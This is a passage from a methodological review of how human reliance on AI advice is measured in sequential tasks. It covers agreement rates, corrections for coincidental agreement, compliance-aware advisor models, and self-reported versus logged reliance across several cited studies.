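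When some of the advice is bad, the agreement rate is a poor measure of how good people's decisions are. Jakubik and colleagues point out that people who rely on an AI equally often can differ widely in accuracy. In a task with two options and an AI that is right 8 times out of 12, a person who agrees with it 9 times makes 11 right decisions if the three recommendations they override are wrong, but only 5 if all three are right.

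An apparent success can look different when the results are split by whether the advice was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people got no better at overriding wrong advice, which they did 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the explanations affected agreement with right and wrong advice about equally. If most advice is right, anything that makes people follow it slightly more often will raise appropriate reliance, even if they are no better at spotting errors.

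RAIR and RSR guard against this because they can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only which features mattered, and a lower RSR than people who got no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, since the rise could be anywhere from 0.3 to 32.9% and the fall from 1.0 to 24.6%. Most likely, examples made people more willing to switch to the advisor's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

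### What linked moves do to the numbers

All of these measures come from tasks in which one answer doesn't affect the next question. In a grid game, a move can change the player's later options, so researchers need to interpret the action log more carefully.

Moves by the same person aren't independent, because some players comply more than others and a single plan can produce a run of overrides. Treating every move as separate evidence makes results look more precise than they are. If moves by the same player correlate at 0.2, the 336 moves that the 28 taxi players would have made with each type of explanation carry about as much information as 105 independent moves, and the margin of error around an agreement rate of 75% grows from about 5 points to about 8. Researchers can allow for differences between people with a mixed-effects model, which gives each participant their own baseline tendency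 to agree. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) uses one to analyze advice-taking. A baseline per person doesn't account for runs within a game, so a grid study would also have to model how each move depends on the previous one.

Overriding advice also changes the advice that follows, which can distort the rate. On the charger board, a player who goes round the top overrides the advisor twice, at the start and in the top left corner. If they take the advised move at every later step, they match the advice on three of five moves, while a player who always follows the advisor matches on three of three. An average over all moves also gives the first player more weight because they made more moves. Averaging each player's rate instead fixes the weighting, but the two rates still cover different sets of positions.

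An agreement rate also counts the wanderer's two overrides equally, though only the one at the start loses points. One remedy is to weight each step by the gap between the best and second-best Q-values. The five steps on the route along the top then get weights of 2, 0, 0, 2 and 2, so the weighted agreement rate is 4/6, or 67%, instead of 60%. State importance would give all five steps the same weight. Another remedy is to add up Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) over the overrides, where a is the advised move and a′ the player's. This gives a total loss of 2 points.

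If the Q-values come from the advisor, no override can score higher than the advised move, because the advisor recommends the move it rates highest. A player who correctly spots a mistake therefore gets a lower score for it. To avoid this, researchers need to estimate the value of each move independently of the advisor. They can solve a small board exactly, and on a large one they can simulate many continuations from each move.

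Delayed results make the log even harder to interpret. In Parakh and Feigh's naval game, 26 people played six games of up to seven minutes, allocating aircraft once a minute. The researchers logged every recommendation and decision. Players changed their strategy more after bad results than after good ones, but they often failed to identify which decisions had caused the bad results and tended to blame one of the two advisors. So if a player stops following the attack advisor after a defeat, that doesn't mean the attack advice was bad, or even that the player had seen it fail.

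Such studies need both good and bad advice. The game also had well-trained and poorly trained advisors, but the poorly trained ones appeared only in the easy games and the well-trained ones only in the medium and hard games. If players agreed more with the better advisors, the reason could be that they needed more help in the harder games.

### Unaided play as a baseline

The most natural way to estimate m is to let people play without advice first. *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration* (Bao, Danwitz and colleagues, 2022) did this with a game that has the same kind of advisor but isn't played on a grid. Players choose one of ten boxes, 70 times. Each box gives a varying number of points around its own fixed average. Players have to discover these averages, so they must decide when to try an unfamiliar box and when to stay with the best one so far. Each choice leaves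 the boxes unchanged but gives the player and the advisor new information about them, which affects the next recommendation.

The advisor scores each box as μ + φσ, where μ is its estimate of the average payout, σ is its uncertainty about that estimate, and φ sets how much it favors exploration. For example, a familiar box might have an estimate of 60 and an uncertainty of 2, while an untried box has an estimate of 50 and an uncertainty of 10. With φ = 0.4, the familiar box scores higher, 60.8 to 54. With φ = 3.3, the untried box scores higher, 83 to 66.6. Bao and colleagues used these two settings and a balanced one of 1.4. In simulations, all three advisors earned nearly the same on their own, about 61 or 62 points per choice.

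The analysis covers 587 people. Everyone first played three rounds alone. For the next three rounds, some got advice from one of three advisors, while a control group continued alone. Bao and colleagues expected people to follow an advisor that favored exploration about as much as they did.

Players matched the cautious advisor on 57 of 70 choices, the balanced one on 54 and the exploring one on 35. They were most willing to follow an advisor that explored less than they did, and similarity in itself didn't make them more willing. Bao and colleagues suggest that people take consistent recommendations as a sign of expertise. Players with the cautious or balanced advisor also earned more than the control group, by 1.6 and 2.0 points per choice. The gain with the exploring advisor was 1.1 points and fell just short of significance (p = 0.074).

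Coincidence could explain part of this pattern. The cautious advisor keeps marking the box with the best record, which many players would pick anyway, so its m is high. To account for this, Bao and colleagues fitted a model to each player. They estimated the player's own taste for exploration from the rounds without advice, then estimated how many points a recommendation seemed to add to a box's appeal. The cautious advisor had the most influence by this measure too, so coincidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The correlation between this measure and the raw number of matches was only 0.43, partly because matches can't rise above 70 however strong the influence. Even so, it suggests that a count of matches is a rough guide to who is being influenced.

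A weakness of the model is that it assumes players' tastes stay as they were in the early rounds. The control group, which got no advice, switched boxes about 32 times per round at first and only 22 times later. If players with an advisor switched less over time in the same way, the model would attribute some of that change to the recommendations, and it would overstate the cautious advisor's influence the most. A simple check would be to run each advisor while the control group played, without showing its advice, and count how often players chose the box it would have marked. Bao and colleagues don't report such a count.

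They report a feedback loop that may occur in any game with a responsive advisor. When players ignored suggestions to explore, the untried boxes remained uncertain, so the advisor kept recommending them. As a result, the players who least wanted to explore seemed to get mostly suggestions to explore. Their low agreement rates are partly a result of their earlier overrides.

### Asking first, or predicting the answer

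Unaided games give an average m, but to calculate RAIR and RSR, researchers need to know which move the player intended at each step. They could hide the advice until the player has picked a cell, then reveal it and allow a change. In a game of 54 steps this would be tedious, and it would probably change the result. He and colleagues mention earlier research in which asking people for an initial decision was one of three techniques that reduced over-reliance. Players who are always asked first would therefore be more careful than players who see the advised cell marked from the start. Asking on a few randomly chosen steps would be a reasonable compromise, especially if some players were never asked, so that researchers could measure how much asking affects players' choices.

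Another option is to pause the game and show everyone the same set of positions. The players then face identical advice whatever they did earlier, and the researchers can decide where it is wrong. They can't do this during ordinary play, because at step 5 one player may be next to the charger and another in the far corner, and the same kind of error will set one of them back much more than the other. The drawback is that play doesn't continue from a test position. Someone who would hesitate to follow a strange suggestion during a game, with the rest of the shift at stake, may readily try it when nothing comes afterwards, so fixed positions work best as an addition to the game log.

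Li, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Decision Supports based on Theory of Mind Modeling*, predicted players' moves instead of asking players what they planned to do. In their bomb-disposal game, a player comes across up to 12 bombs and decides each time whether to defuse the bomb alone or call teammates, which takes longer. A statistical model of each player learns from their moves and predicts the next one. The advisor gives advice only when the model predicts with confidence that the player's next move will differ from a trained agent's. Among players who got no help, the model predicted 86.4% of moves correctly.

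There were 214 valid participants in four groups. Players who got personalised advice took the advised action 86.9% of the time. Another group got advice equally often but at random moments, and took it 90.1% of the time. The personalised advice did slightly worse on this simple compliance rate, probably because, as Li and colleagues note, the random advice sometimes recommended what players were going to do anyway.

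Correcting for coincidence shows roughly how much this matters. With only two actions, whenever the model is wrong about a player, that player was already about to take the advised action. If the model's error rate was the usual 13.6%, m was about 0.14 and α about 0.85 for personalised advice. For random advice to have the same α, players would have to choose the advised action unprompted in about 35% of rounds. With two options and practised players, the true share is probably well above that, which would mean the personalised advice was more persuasive. The error rate is the weakest part of this estimate, because the model may have been less accurate in the rounds where it expected a mistake.

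Li and colleagues also measured what they call long-term compliance. Each piece of advice came with a reason, such as the time it takes to call for help, and they checked whether that factor then appeared in the model of how the player made decisions. It did after 48.1% of personalised interventions and 22.7% of random ones. This measure is closer to learning than to obedience, and an agreement rate couldn't capture it. But the design favours personalised advice in this comparison, because that advice targeted factors the player seemed to be overlooking. Random advice must sometimes have mentioned a factor the player already considered, which couldn't newly appear in the model. The scores are better evidence, because players who received personalised advice did significantly better than all three other groups, including the one that received advice just as often but at random moments.

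## Models and simulations of players who follow only some of the advice

The correction for coincidental agreement assumes that on each step a player takes the suggestion with probability α and otherwise does what they would have done without it. For any move a in a state s, this gives the mixture model:

P(a | s) = α × [1 if a is the advised move, otherwise 0] + (1 − α) × π(a | s)

Here π is the player's own policy, which gives the probability of each move they might make without advice. Researchers can use the model to predict how well a player will score with a given advisor, and to design advisors for people who often ignore advice.

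### When correct advice lowers the score

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives an example with two choices. At the first, going left ends the game with 0.5 points, and going right leads to the second choice. There, going left loses 1 point and going right earns 1 point. The best play is to go right twice, for a total of 1 point.

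An inexperienced player always goes left at the first choice, and would pick at random if they reached the second. Without advice, this player scores 0.5 every time. An advisor recommends going right at both choices.

- With probability 1 − α, the player ignores the first suggestion, goes left and gets 0.5. This adds (1 − α)/2 to the average score.
- With probability α, the player goes right. At the second choice, they take the advice with probability α and earn 1 point, and otherwise pick at random, which earns 0 on average. Reaching the second choice is therefore worth α, and this adds α × α.

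The average score is (1 − α)/2 + α². It is lowest at α = 0.25, where the player averages 0.4375, compared with 0.5 alone. The advice helps only if α is above 0.5.

Both recommendations are correct, but the first leads the player to a place where they need the second, and they may not follow it. If α is below 0.5, the best advice for this player is to go left.

A player who gets that advice was going left anyway, so their agreement rate is 100% even though the advice has had no effect. An advisor that adapts to people's habits can therefore have a high agreement rate even if nobody relies on it.

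### Estimating α and the player's habits together

The advisor needs estimates of α and π to adapt. Dieckow and Murena's advisor starts with no data about the player and uses Bayes' rule after every move to update the probability of each possible type of player. It multiplies each type's probability by the chance that this type would have made the observed move, which it gets from the mixture model, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

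Suppose a player on the charger board is one of four types, all equally likely at first. The player's α is either 0.2 or 0.8, and their own habit in the starting cell is either to go right 90% of the time and up 10%, or the reverse. The advisor suggests "right" and the player goes right. In the next game, the advisor suggests "up" in the same cell, and the player goes right again.

| Type of player | Chance of the first move | Belief after the first move | Belief after both moves |
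|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2, usually goes right | 0.92 | 31% | 75% |
| α = 0.2, usually goes up | 0.28 | 9% | 3% |
| α = 0.8, usually goes right | 0.98 | 33% | 20% |
| α = 0.8, usually goes up | 0.82 | 27% | 2% |

The first move mostly rules out a stubborn player who likes going up. The advisor still can't tell whether the player went right because of the advice or out of habit. The second move is much more informative because the advice conflicts with the habit. But "up" was bad advice, so an advisor that always recommends the best move to a good player will learn very little about α.

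Dieckow and Murena's advisor draws several possible players from its current beliefs, works out the best plan of advice for each, and picks a suggestion at random from those plans, so it is more likely to suggest moves that more of the plans recommend. It doesn't choose suggestions for what they would reveal about the player.

### What the grid-world simulations found

Dieckow and Murena tested the method in a grid world where reaching a target earns 1 point and each step loses 0.01. Landmarks attract or repel each player, creating habits that can conflict with the shortest route. All the players were simulated, and Dieckow and Murena leave human testing to future work.

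In the first experiment, the advisor knew the player's habits and α. Across 20 randomly generated sets of preferences, advice adapted to the player earned more on average than advice to take the best route, and its results varied less. The advantage was greatest when α was low. In a second experiment, the advisor used a wrong value of α, and scores fell most when it greatly overestimated how often the player would follow its advice.

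The third experiment was the main test of the Bayesian method. With α at 0.3 or below, the advisor that had to learn about the player clearly outperformed one that always recommended the best route, and did as well as one that knew the player from the start. However, Dieckow and Murena designed this board by hand with strongly repellent zones, which favoured an advisor that takes habits into account. With a player who moved at random, the learning advisor did about as well as the one recommending the best route.

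In the last experiment, α decreased over time and the advisor could stay silent. It saved its suggestions for the states where they mattered most.

These results show that the method works if people behave like the model. The simulated players took advice with some probability and otherwise followed their own policy, so we can't learn from the simulations whether people do the same.

### Advice that allows for being ignored

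People override advice often enough for this to matter. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode a tool's recommendations 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. If the merchants agreed with the tool on the other 29%, their α was at most 0.29, since some of that agreement was probably coincidence.

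Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use the same mixture model to calculate the best advice for any α. They replace the original game with one in which the moves are suggestions. If the suggestion is "right", the player goes right with probability α and behaves as usual with probability 1 − α. Standard planning methods can then find the best suggestion in every state.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that such advice never leaves the player worse off on average than no advice, if the advisor has the right α and π. In some games, advice that assumes perfect obedience can be arbitrarily worse than no advice. They also show that when decisions don't affect later situations, the best advice is the same whatever α is, so studies that use one-off tasks, as most research on AI advice does, can't detect this problem.

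The loss from advice that assumes perfect obedience depends on what people do when they ignore it. In one calculation, an operator decides whether to repair a machine or wait. If the operator always waits by habit, this advice is still the best when α is at least 0.88, but at lower values it can lose up to 13.34% compared with adapted advice. If the operator already tends to repair the machine once it breaks, the loss is at most about 0.5% for α above 0.35, and never more than 4.01%.

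If an advisor knows only that α lies within some range, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that planning for the lowest value gives the best worst-case result. This is consistent with the simulated harm from overestimating α, but planning for a low α can also lower the score. In the two-choice game, an advisor that believes α is 0.25 when it is really 0.75 recommends going left, and the player scores 0.5 instead of 0.69. The opposite mistake lowers the score by only 0.06, though it leaves the player worse off than without advice.

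*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach for an advisor that can learn over many games. The algorithm's initial estimate is that people follow every suggestion, and it lowers that estimate as they override advice. This method learns efficiently, but the initial overestimate worsens results in the early games, so it doesn't suit an experiment in which each person plays for twelve steps.

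These papers also define "adherence" differently. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use it to mean α, while Chen and colleagues use it to mean the total probability that the player makes the advised move, including moves they would have made anyway. A player who accepts half the advice and would otherwise make the advised move half the time has an adherence of 0.5 in the first paper and 0.75 in the second.

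Chen and colleagues also let the advisor stay silent and gave it a small penalty for each piece of advice. They tested this on a 7-by-20 grid based on the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird collects stars and must avoid walls. The players were again simulated, with one going for nearby stars and the other avoiding nearby walls. The advisor mostly stayed silent with the star collector where there were few walls, and with the wall avoider where there were few stars.

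In a study with people, the steps where the advisor is silent would show what players do without advice. But the advisor is silent where it expects the player to do well, so these steps would make players look more skilled than they are in the positions where they get advice.

### People don't quite behave like the mixture

Researchers can test the mixture model's prediction that advice never makes people more likely to choose a move it doesn't recommend. Under the model, such a move has probability (1 − α)π(a | s), which can't be higher than its probability without advice.

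Elmalech, Sarne and colleagues (2015), in *When Suboptimal Rules*, report results that conflict with this. In their study, 300 people each played one of two games, neither of which has linked moves. In one, players bid for a company whose value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only the owner knows this value, and the owner accepts any bid above it. The company is worth x times as much to the player.

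When x is 1.6, the best bid is 0, even though buying looks attractive. If an owner accepts a bid of 60, the company is worth 30 on average to the owner and 48 to the player, who paid 60 for it. When x is above 2, the best bid is 100. Few people see this, and without advice only 3% of bids were optimal.

One group received the best bid as advice. Another received a bid shifted towards what people find natural, such as 11 instead of 0 when x was 1.6. For x above 2, 43% of bids in the group with optimal advice were within 10 of the best bid, compared with 64% in the group with shifted advice. For x below 2, the figures were 35% and 40%. Expected profits were also higher with the shifted advice. The reported significance test covers all three groups, including the one without advice, so it doesn't test the difference between the two kinds of advice on its own.

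When the shifted advice was a little below 100, between 16% and 30% of people bid exactly 100, the best bid. Only 3% found it without advice. Elmalech and colleagues suggest that advice people reject can still change how they think about the problem, an effect the mixture model can't represent.

There is also evidence that α depends on earlier advice. When x was 1 or 3, both advisors recommended the optimal bid, but people bid better if their advisor gave shifted advice for other values of x. Elmalech and colleagues think these people had come to trust their advisor more.

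Elmalech and colleagues give imperfect advice for a different reason than Grand-Clément and Pauphilet. In the two-choice game, the chance α that the player follows advice is fixed, and the best advice changes because of what the player may do next. Elmalech and colleagues expect α to rise when advice is more intuitive, so they multiply the chance that people will accept a piece of advice by how much they gain if they do. For example, advice that gains 2 points and has a 30% chance of acceptance is worth 0.6 points, while advice that gains 1 point and has an 80% chance is worth 0.8.

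The method may work less well when the same person gets advice repeatedly. Levy and Sarne, in *Intelligent Advice Provisioning for Repeated Interaction* (2016), question whether methods designed for a single piece of advice suit repeated use, and develop two alternatives aimed at users' profit or satisfaction. People may also object to deliberately being given second-best advice. Dove, Balestra and colleagues, in *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?* (2020), asked 1,589 people whether an app should show advice that works better if followed or advice that more people will follow. Most preferred the first, but the choice was hypothetical and doesn't show which advice they would have taken.

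### Tips in a virtual kitchen

*Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) provides the best human data on advice in a game where earlier decisions affect later ones. Players run a virtual kitchen and assign chopping, cooking and plating to workers with different skills, trying to finish four burgers in as few steps as possible. Giving a free worker a job they are bad at can hold up a later burger, so leaving them idle is sometimes better.

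In the harder version, 1,011 people played two rounds with a full staff and then four rounds without the chef. During the last four, they saw one of three tips or no tip:

- "Server should cook twice" came from an algorithm that used Q-values and the logs of earlier players to estimate which simple rule would improve people's results the most.
- "Server should cook once" was the tip that earlier players most often chose as helpful.
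- "Sous-chef should plate twice" came from a simpler algorithm that tried to make people's moves match the best play, regardless of how much each move mattered.

People followed the first tip less than the second because the server is slow at cooking, but the first tip worked much better. In the final round, the players who saw it needed 37.1 steps on average, significantly fewer than any other group. Of these players, 19% finished in 34 steps, the fewest possible, compared with fewer than 1% in every other group.

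So intuitive advice doesn't always produce better results, even when people follow it more. One likely reason the bidding game turned out differently is that the kitchen players could see whether the tip worked. Compliance with the first tip more than doubled over the four rounds. Elmalech and colleagues hid all results until the end, so their players couldn't learn during the game that strange advice was good.

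People who saw no tip had the server cook once about as often as people who were told to. By the usual correction, α for this tip is therefore close to zero, despite high compliance. But people who saw the tip still finished faster, so it must have influenced something that the compliance rate didn't measure.

The third tip made people slower than no tip did, even though following it was part of the best play. Bastani and colleagues suggest that it drew attention to plating at the end of the game, when the bottleneck was cooking. This is evidence from human players that correct advice can do harm, although the cause isn't quite the same as in the two-choice game.

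Players who saw the first tip also became more likely to have the server chop once, another part of the best play that no tip mentioned. Their own policy had changed, but the mixture model treats that policy as fixed, so it would have to count the improvement as either skill they already had or noise.

A tip is a rule for a whole round rather than a new suggestion at each step, so these compliance rates aren't directly comparable with agreement rates in a grid world. But they are good reason to doubt that either α or π stays constant during a game.

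Some newer models relax these assumptions. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) lets each recommendation affect how willing a patient is to follow later ones, for instance because frequent demands are tiring. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) allows any pattern of responses to each recommendation in each situation. That could describe a player who sees "right" and sets off around the top. But with 17 possible moves, describing a taxi player's responses in just one situation would take 272 probabilities, too many to estimate from a twelve-step game. The mixture model has important errors, but it is hard to replace using the data that most studies collect.

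### Raising scores by removing moves

In the wildfire game of Straitouri and colleagues, players can't ignore the advice, because the system removes some of their possible moves. At each step, the player puts out the fire in one of the burning cells that the system has left available in a 10-by-10 forest, and then the fire may spread.

The reward subtracts a point for each cell that catches fire, so the 29.65% gain over unaided play means that players lost roughly 30% fewer cells. They also beat the AI alone by 2.31%.

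People scored higher than the agent when choosing from a list of cells that it made. If they had always chosen its top-ranked cell, they would have matched its score, so the gain must have come from the times they chose another one. The agent often rates its top-ranked cell only slightly above the next, and people were apparently good at choosing between such options.

When players are free to ignore advice, a player and an advisor together can earn more than either would alone. In one of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's examples, the player earns 0.50 alone and the advisor earns 0.55 alone, but a player who follows about half of the advice earns 0.78. The advisor leads the player to a state the player would never have reached otherwise, where the player's own habit is better than the advisor's plan.

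The wildfire game doesn't measure voluntary reliance, because players don't see which cell the agent rates highest, and when only one cell is available, they have to pick it. To measure voluntary reliance, researchers would have to mark the agent's highest-rated cell and leave all the burning cells available.

### Why a score can't measure reliance

A game score depends on how good the advice is, how often the player follows it, and how well they play when they don't. The two-choice game shows how hard it is to separate these three factors. All the players below go left at the first choice unless they follow advice to go right.

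| Advice | α | Chance of choosing right alone at the second choice | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Right both times | 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Left | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Right both times | 0.25 | 50% | 0.44 |
| Right both times | 0.25 | 75% | 0.53 |

The first three players have the same average score, although one ignores all the advice, one takes half of it and one takes all of it. The last two get the same advice and follow it equally often, but the advice hurts one and helps the other because they differ in skill. The taxi players' higher average score with ADESSE is ambiguous in the same way.

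*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* interprets people's scores in one-off tasks by comparing them with the person's score alone, the AI's score alone, and the best score anyone could get by combining the AI's prediction with the one the person made before seeing the advice. In a game of linked moves, the best combination is harder to calculate because each choice changes the later ones, but researchers can still measure how people play without advice and how the advisor plays by itself. The wildfire study includes both of these baselines but no voluntary advice. Advice is voluntary in the taxi study, which lacks both baselines. The kitchen study comes closest to allowing the full comparison, with tips that people could ignore, a group without tips, and a known best possible result.

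## Self-ratings: how far players say they followed the advice

Players have some idea of what they would have done without advice, which neither a log of moves nor a score shows, so it makes sense to ask them how much they followed it. The taxi questionnaire did this with one question, "How much did you follow the given advices?", answered on a 5-point scale.

### What a player has to do to answer

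The player has just made twelve moves, probably spending most of a minute on each, and now has to summarize how far they followed the advice. Few players will have counted how often they did. They may mostly remember moves that stood out, such as an override that led straight to a passenger, and these may not be typical.

The player also has to decide what counts as following. Take the earlier example of someone whose first choice matches the advice in six of twelve positions and whose final choice matches it in nine. This player could honestly give three different answers:

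| What "following" means to the player | Share | Point on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ending up on the advised move | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4 |
| Giving way after wanting a different move | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 |
| Making a move because of the advice | 3 of 12 (25%) | 2 |

The last column assumes that 1 means never, 5 means always and the points between are evenly spaced.

Near misses also make self-ratings harder to interpret. If the advisor marks a cell two to the right and the player moves one to the right, the log records an override, but the player may feel that they followed the advice. The taxi question helps by specifying the advice "marked with blue". With ADESSE, though, someone who chose their moves using the arrows in the other cells might well say they had followed the advice.

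Finally, the player has to turn a rough share into a point on the scale. Two people may both remember taking the advice on eight moves out of twelve, yet one ticks 3 and the other 4. This matters a lot when comparing players with each other or ratings with logs, but less when comparing ADESSE with LIME, because each person played with both and someone who likes high numbers will probably use them both times.

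### What one five-point answer can support

The answers are ordered, so researchers can count how many people chose each point, report the median, and test whether players tended to give a higher rating with one type of explanation. The sign test, for example, uses only the direction in which each player's rating changed. On a five-point scale, many of the 28 players will give the same rating twice. If 12 do, at least 13 of the other 16 must change in the same direction for p to fall below 0.05. A split of 12 to 4 gives p = 0.08.

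Averaging the ratings also assumes that the steps between them are equal, and the average can mislead when they aren't. Suppose players use 1 for "never", 5 for "always", and 2, 3 and 4 for roughly 40%, 50% and 60%. Two players who both tick 4 have followed about 60% of the advice. Two who tick 2 and 5 have a lower average rating, 3.5, but have followed about 70% of the advice on average.

Labelling the points with percentages would reduce this problem, but it would be better to ask for a number, with a question such as "On how many of the twelve moves did you choose the blue cell?" Researchers could then compare the answer with the log to measure how accurately players remember their moves. A second question could ask on how many moves the advice changed what the player was going to do. The player in the example would answer nine and three, and researchers would not have to guess which meaning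 of "follow" the player had in mind.

Using several items about reliance would also let researchers estimate how noisy the answers are. In *The Devil You Don't Know*, a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) measured self-rated reliance with four items and reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84. Alpha gets closer to 1 as the items correlate more strongly and as the number of items grows. If the four items are equally good, an alpha of 0.84 means that any two of them correlate at about 0.57, which is also the reliability of a single item. A true correlation of 0.8 between reliance and some behaviour would then be measured as about 0.73 with all four items and only 0.60 with one.

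But items can be consistent with one another and still measure the wrong thing. Only one of Hood's four items, "I relied on the AI Agent's recommendations," is about what the person did. The others are about whether using the AI's information is a good idea, whether someone would do well to rely on its recommendations, and whether the AI was a reliable source. Someone who ignored an advisor they thought excellent would disagree with the item about their own behavior and agree with the rest.

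### Following a slot-machine advisor

In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) collected both ratings and behaviour. Their 52 participants played a multi-armed bandit game with six slot machines. Each machine paid between 0 and 4 points with its own fixed odds, and players had 30 pulls to find a good one and profit from it. As in the ten-box game of Bao and colleagues, each decision affects later ones only through what the player learns from it.

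On each pull, players named a machine, saw the advisor's suggestion, and made their final choice. Everyone played alone and with each of four advisors. Two advisors suggested the machine with the best average so far, one usually and the other occasionally, and otherwise picked one at random. The other two added a bonus to the averages of machines that players had seldom tried, and for one advisor this bonus shrank to zero by the last pull.

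| Advisor | Points lost when playing by itself | "I trusted the agent" | "I followed the agent's advice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking bonus | 22 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Full bonus | 23 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Random 10% of the time | 36 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Random 90% of the time | 40 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Points lost are relative to always choosing the best machine. The ratings are averages on a Likert scale, but Pandya and colleagues don't report how many points the scale had, so it is unclear how high a rating of 4.7 is.

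With each of the four advisors, players switched to the suggestion on only about 4% of pulls, or roughly once per game. Yet they said they had followed some advisors more than others.

The players' ratings may have had some basis. Pandya and colleagues also measured how many pulls it took before people chose the machines an advisor suggested. As a baseline, they worked out what each advisor would have suggested in games people had played alone. Without seeing any advice, people took 5.4 pulls on average to choose what the shrinking-bonus advisor would have suggested, compared with fewer than 2 when they saw its suggestions. So the advice had an effect, but mostly on later choices, and the advisor that sped players up the most also got the highest rating for following.

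The rating is harder to justify for the advisor that was random 10% of the time. Players took about 2.5 pulls to choose the option it suggested, whether or not they saw the suggestion, yet they rated how much they followed it at 3.8. They probably counted coincidental matches as following, because this advisor, like the cautious one in the ten-box game, mostly suggests the option with the best record so far.

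Players also disagreed sharply about this advisor. Pandya and colleagues sorted the players by hand into two groups based on how they had played alone. The 21 people in the first group tried nearly all the machines and then settled on one or two. The 31 in the second kept trying machines at about the same rate throughout. For "I followed the agent's advice", the first group gave this advisor an average of 2.7 and the second gave it 4.2. If the margins in the paper are standard errors, the gap is about three standard errors wide and unlikely to be due to chance. However, the researchers formed the groups after looking at how people played. The two groups rated the other three advisors about the same.

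The paper gives the delays for each advisor but not for each group, so readers can't check whether the second group really followed the advisor more. The second group may have taken more of the advice, or may have agreed with more of it to begin with. They may also have given higher ratings because they had done well with this advisor. In the second group, 39% got their best score with it, compared with 7% of the first group.

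### Rating an advisor badly and following it anyway

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) appears to show a much wider gap between ratings and behaviour. Students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model and answered those five again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. On the first four of the five, it was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Afterwards, students rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation.

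In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, they didn't.

| Assistant's first four answers | Students learned the correct answers | Followed it on the last question | Would follow it in a real situation (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | yes | 95% | 4.1 |
| Half right | yes | 80% | 3.9 |
| All wrong | yes | 61% | 2.5 |
| All right | no | 90% | 4.5 |
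| Half right | no | 88% | 3.9 |
| All wrong | no | 89% | 3.9 |

In the third row, students had watched the assistant get all four questions wrong and rated it 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had just changed their answer on its advice.

This is less contradictory than it sounds, because the 2.5 is a prediction about real situations, where more might be at stake, rather than a description of what students did in the experiment. The last question was also the one they felt least sure about among those they had got right, or among those they had got wrong. Jones and colleagues assume that someone with confidence c in their answer would switch by chance with probability (1 − c)/2. On that assumption, with an average confidence of 21%, about 40% of students would have switched by chance. In a third experiment, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence,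 and the always-wrong assistant persuaded only 21% of those who had learned the correct answers along the way.

There is also no known way to convert a rating into a percentage, so we can't say that a 2.5 is too low for 61%. A fairer test is whether ratings and behaviour rank the assistants in the same order, and in the first experiment they did. They also broadly agreed in a fourth experiment, where some advisors were people. Participants followed the language model more often than the human advisors (83% against 65%) and rated it as more reliable.

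In the second experiment, students followed all three assistants equally often on the last question, but they estimated that the always-right assistant had made fewer mistakes than the other two. The difference in how likely they said they were to follow it in real life could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have had a suspicion too weak to act on.

The researchers also suggest that students judged the assistants by how often they had followed each one's advice. Over the first four questions, when student and assistant disagreed, students switched to the always-right assistant's answer 83% of the time and to the always-wrong assistant's answer 53% of the time. A rating of all five conversations would reflect this, and would differ from behaviour only because the researchers compared it with the last conversation alone. The taxi item's rating should therefore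 be compared with the log of the same twelve moves it covers, not with a single memorable move or the next game.

The questions were separate, but the students' experience of the assistant carried over from one to the next, as it would in a grid game. However, a taxi player who overrides the advice is never told which move was correct. They see only whether a passenger turned up, so their situation is closer to the second experiment than to the first.

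### Feeling more reliant without relying more

In one of Hood's experiments, business analysts and editors counted the errors in four short texts. An AI agent suggested a count for each text, either as a single number or as a table of six statistical models from which people had to pick the best fit. Hood calls the table the more explainable format. Only half the participants could choose their format.

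People with a choice rated their reliance on the agent at 4.1 out of 7, and people without one rated it at 3.1. This difference is highly significant, but the counts of people with a choice were not significantly closer to the agent's (p = 0.48). Giving people this small choice seems to have made them feel that they relied on the agent more, without changing how much they actually did.

The format also seemed to affect ratings but not behaviour. People's ratings of their reliance differed between the single number and the table (3.9 against 3.3), but closeness to the agent's count didn't. However, the monograph contradicts itself about which format got the higher rating. The results section gives it to the single number, while the summary of key findings and an appendix that breaks down the same ratings by whether people had a choice give it to the table. In an earlier experiment, 47 imagery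 analysts counted cars in satellite photographs. Their ratings also differed by format (3.7 against 3.4, p = 0.06), but their behaviour didn't differ significantly. The monograph therefore supports the claim that the format can change ratings without changing behaviour, but it doesn't establish which format makes people feel more reliant.

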